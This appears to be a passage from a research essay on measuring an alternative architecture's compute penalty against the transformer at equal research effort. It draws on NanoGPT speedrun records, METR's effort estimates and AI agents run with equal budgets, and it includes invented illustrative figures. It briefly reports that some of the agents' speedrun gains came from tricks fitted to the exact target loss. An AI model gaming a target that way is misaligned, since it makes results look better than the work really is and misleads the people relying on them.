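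Training took 45 minutes in May 2024 and about 3 minutes in January 2025. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reports a record of 81.2 seconds in May 2026. A post listed in June on Backlist, a site that ranks online posts, announced a time of 77.34 seconds, 35 times faster than the starting code, and credited AI-driven research at a company called Recursive.

METR estimated the hours of work behind these records by combining its interviews with a language model's estimates for every record. It arrived at about 1,650 hours between May 2024 and April 2026, worth roughly $250,000 in wages. Calendar time would be a poor measure of this effort. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near 3 minutes for about half a year and then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds within three months.

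Since January 2025, each 1% improvement has taken about 16 hours on average, or roughly $2,500, with no clear trend. At that rate, making an architecture 1.6 times as efficient would take about 750 hours. The earlier part of the same curve shows that such a simple extrapolation can fail badly.

Before January 2025, each 1% improvement cost only about $200. Contestants made training 15 times faster for about $50,000, mostly by importing known techniques. The next $200,000 of work made training only about 2.3 times faster. Extending the earlier trend on a logarithmic scale would have predicted a further improvement of more than 40,000 times.

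A neglected architecture may be on the steep part of its curve, the flat part, or somewhere between. An analyst who applies the recent rate of 16 hours per 1% could therefore greatly underestimate its gain from the first few hundred hours, and one who applies the earlier rate could overestimate by far more. An analyst who has only the transformer's curve also has to assume that the alternative's curve has the same shape.

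The hour estimates are uncertain. METR compared the language model's estimates with contestants' own for six records and multiplied all of the model's estimates by 1.58 to correct them, but the 95% interval for that factor runs from 1.07 to 2.62. The estimates leave out the research behind borrowed ideas, although three of the six records drew on outside papers. They may also miss the work of people who never set a record. Even successful contestants spend most of their time on ideas that fail, and djdumpling's team tried dozens before finding one that saved 0.6 seconds.

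The contest measures time, while a compute penalty is measured in operations. Gundlach estimates in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that faster execution accounts for a factor of only about 1.1 of the speedup since 2024, and that almost all the rest came from needing fewer operations. Time is therefore a fair proxy for compute here. The contest's starting code was already highly optimised, so time would be a worse proxy for an alternative architecture without fast code.

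Some of the gains may apply only to this contest. Gundlach notes that the contest's founder doesn't expect all of them to work in larger models, and that some may help only at one particular model size. Gundlach found similar gains at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though they were slightly larger for the smaller model. This suggests that the gains hold for models of moderate size, but the result doesn't cover the much larger models that the transformer's reputation is based on.

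### Equal budgets for automated researchers

AI agents that run experiments could make equal effort much easier to define. A team could give copies of the same agent the same number of tokens and GPU hours for each architecture and compare the results. It could also repeat the process several times from the same starting point, which a human research field cannot do.

Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, analysed 10,469 experiments that two agents, running on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran over 27 days. The task was to detect collisions in dashcam videos. Each experiment combined a frozen pretrained vision network, the backbone, with a small trainable network, the encoder, which processed the backbone's output over time. In 838 experiments that ran after Li had fixed several serious bugs, the combination of backbone and encoder explained 94% of the variance in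 scores, and other settings explained the remaining 6%.

The 94% depends heavily on how many experiments the agents ran with each combination. When Li sampled ten experiments from each of 11 combinations, the share fell to 50%. Most of the effect comes from the backbone. Among experiments with the best backbone, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5% of the variance. The backbones differed in pretraining as well as structure. The best one was pretrained on video and several others on still images, so the comparison includes the unequal research effort that an equal-budget test should remove.

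The agents also divided their effort unequally. They concentrated on what seemed to work, and 52.6% of all experiments used the backbone that eventually won. This is a sensible way to find a good model, but it gives the early leader more tuning than its rivals.

Even with equal budgets, explained variance would not be a matched-effort penalty. It is the squared variation between the groups' averages divided by the total squared variation. The result has no units of compute and depends on which settings people try, as these invented scores show:

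| Search | Scores of A | Scores of B | Variance explained by architecture | Higher best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow for both | 80, 81, 82 | 70, 71, 72 | 97% | A |
| Wider for B | 80, 81, 82 | 60, 70, 83 | 36% | B |

B's average is 71 in both rows, but the wider search finds a setting that beats A. The penalty at equal effort depends on the best result each architecture can reach, while explained variance depends on averages and spread. If architecture explains a high share of the variance, the architectures may really differ, or nobody may have tried the settings that would have changed the ranking. Adding one very poor architecture would also raise that share without affecting the comparison between the others.

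Giving agents an equal budget for each architecture may also fail to approximate a field's effort, because the agents find too few improvements. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve a speedrun record from March 2026. Opus 4.8 did best, making training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. Two older models found no improvements that held up on retesting. The contest's maintainer judged that only about half of GPT-5.5's gain and 60% of Opus 4.8's came from changes he would accept. Some of the rest came from tricks fitted to the exact target loss.

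A larger budget doesn't necessarily solve this. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents that carried out about 10,000 runs in two weeks, using about 14,000 H200 hours. On a version of the contest that restricts changes mainly to the optimizer and training settings, they cut the number of training steps from 2,990 to 2,930, or 2%. Improvements were hard to find because people had already optimized the code for a long time. Agents would probably find much more to improve in a neglected architecture, and more capable agents will find more in both neglected and heavily optimized ones.

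### Whether agents would be neutral

Giving agents the same budget for each architecture does not guarantee equal treatment, because they learned about machine learning from a literature dominated by transformers. They have more information about good learning rates and common failures for transformers than for most alternatives, which their training data covers far less. Li counts such background knowledge as an advantage of agents over ordinary search algorithms, since it lets them reason about which designs suit a task. In a comparison at equal effort, it also gives transformers an advantage that the budget does not account for.

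The direction of the bias depends on where the agents start. If both architectures start from a basic version, agents can improve the transformer by repeating published work from memory. METR found signs of this when it started agents from an old speedrun record that predated improvements in the models' training data. If each architecture starts from its present state, memory helps less with the transformer, because its known improvements are already in place. Agents working on the alternative could still add any transformer techniques that carry over, so this version of the test might favour the alternative.

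Researchers could measure part of the problem by giving agents an early transformer and checking how many of the agents' improvements match published ones. They could also test several models with different training data to see whether the estimated penalty changes. Neither check would reveal ideas that no agent thinks of because nobody has written about them, and a neglected architecture may need those ideas most.

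Bugs can also cause unequal treatment. In Li's experiments, the code silently ignored the agents' choices of loss function and of how to combine information over time. About 9,000 experiments ran with the wrong settings before people found the bugs. Little-used code is more likely to contain such bugs, so an agent might spend its whole budget on an alternative without ever testing it.

### An invented example

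In this example, every number except 2.6 is invented. Suppose an alternative needs 8 times the compute of a transformer, and work on the transformer since its early days has made it 2.6 times as efficient. That figure is the gain left in the MIT accounting after removing the gains from the original architecture and from better division of compute between model size and data. Suppose also that the alternative already uses improvements that account for half of the 2.6-fold gain on a logarithmic scale.

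Half of 2.6 on a logarithmic scale is √2.6, or about 1.6. If the alternative would gain as much from the missing improvements, or from equivalents of its own, as the transformer did, then g is 1.6 and the matched penalty is 8 / 1.6, or about 5. The penalty would stay at 8 if the alternative already had all the improvements, and would be 8 / 2.6, or about 3.1, if it had none.

More generally, let G be the incumbent's gain, s the share that has carried over, and r how strongly the alternative responds to the missing effort compared with the incumbent. Then

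P_match = P_obs / G^(r(1 − s)).

| Share already carried over | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| Half | 6.3 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| All | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

An analyst can estimate s by listing which improvements the alternative uses, but r restates the assumption of equal gains. An architecture that responds to those improvements twice as strongly as the transformer could almost catch up, while one that responds half as strongly would stay far behind.

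The bottom row also defines "all" generously. It counts the alternative as fully developed once it has copied everything from the transformer, although there may never have been any research on the alternative itself.

The value of G matters just as much. On less favourable readings of the same MIT evidence, the transformer's later gain is about 19 instead of 2.6. With half carried over and equal response, the matched penalty would then be 1.8. With none carried over, it would be 0.4, which would make the alternative the better design. An observed penalty of 8 is therefore compatible with very different conclusions, even if the 8 is accurate.

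### When scaling exponents differ

The example treats the penalty as a single number, which is correct only if both architectures have the same scaling exponent. Suppose the transformer's exponent is 0.093 and the alternative's is 0.067, the values that the MIT study fitted for the modern transformer and the plain LSTM. The observed penalty then grows by a factor of about 2.4 for every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute:

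| Transformer's compute | Observed penalty | Penalty divided by 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| C | 8 | 5 |
| 10 C | 20 | 12 |
| 100 C | 48 | 30 |
| 1,000 C | 117 | 72 |

The correction of 1.6 barely matters at the bottom of this table. A matched penalty of 5, quoted without the scale, could be wrong by more than a factor of ten for a large model.

When the exponents differ, an equal gain in compute is also not an equal gain in loss. With an exponent of 0.093, a 2.6-fold saving in compute is equivalent to cutting the reducible part of the loss by about 8.5%. With an exponent of 0.067, the same cut is equivalent to a 3.8-fold saving, because the alternative's loss falls more slowly as compute grows. If the two architectures gain equally in loss instead of compute, the matched penalty at C in the example falls from 5 to about 4.1. If no improvements carry over, it falls from 3.1 to 2.1.

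The most serious difficulty is that further research could change the exponent. The last column of the table assumes that the missing work would reduce the penalty by the same factor of 1.6 at every scale. Suppose instead that it reduced the penalty by a factor of 1.6 at C and also raised the alternative's exponent to 0.093. The matched penalty would then stay at 5 at every larger scale. At 1,000 times C, the two assumptions give penalties of 72 and 5, and experiments at C alone can't show which is right. To find out, researchers would have to improve the alternative first and then train it over a wide range of compute.
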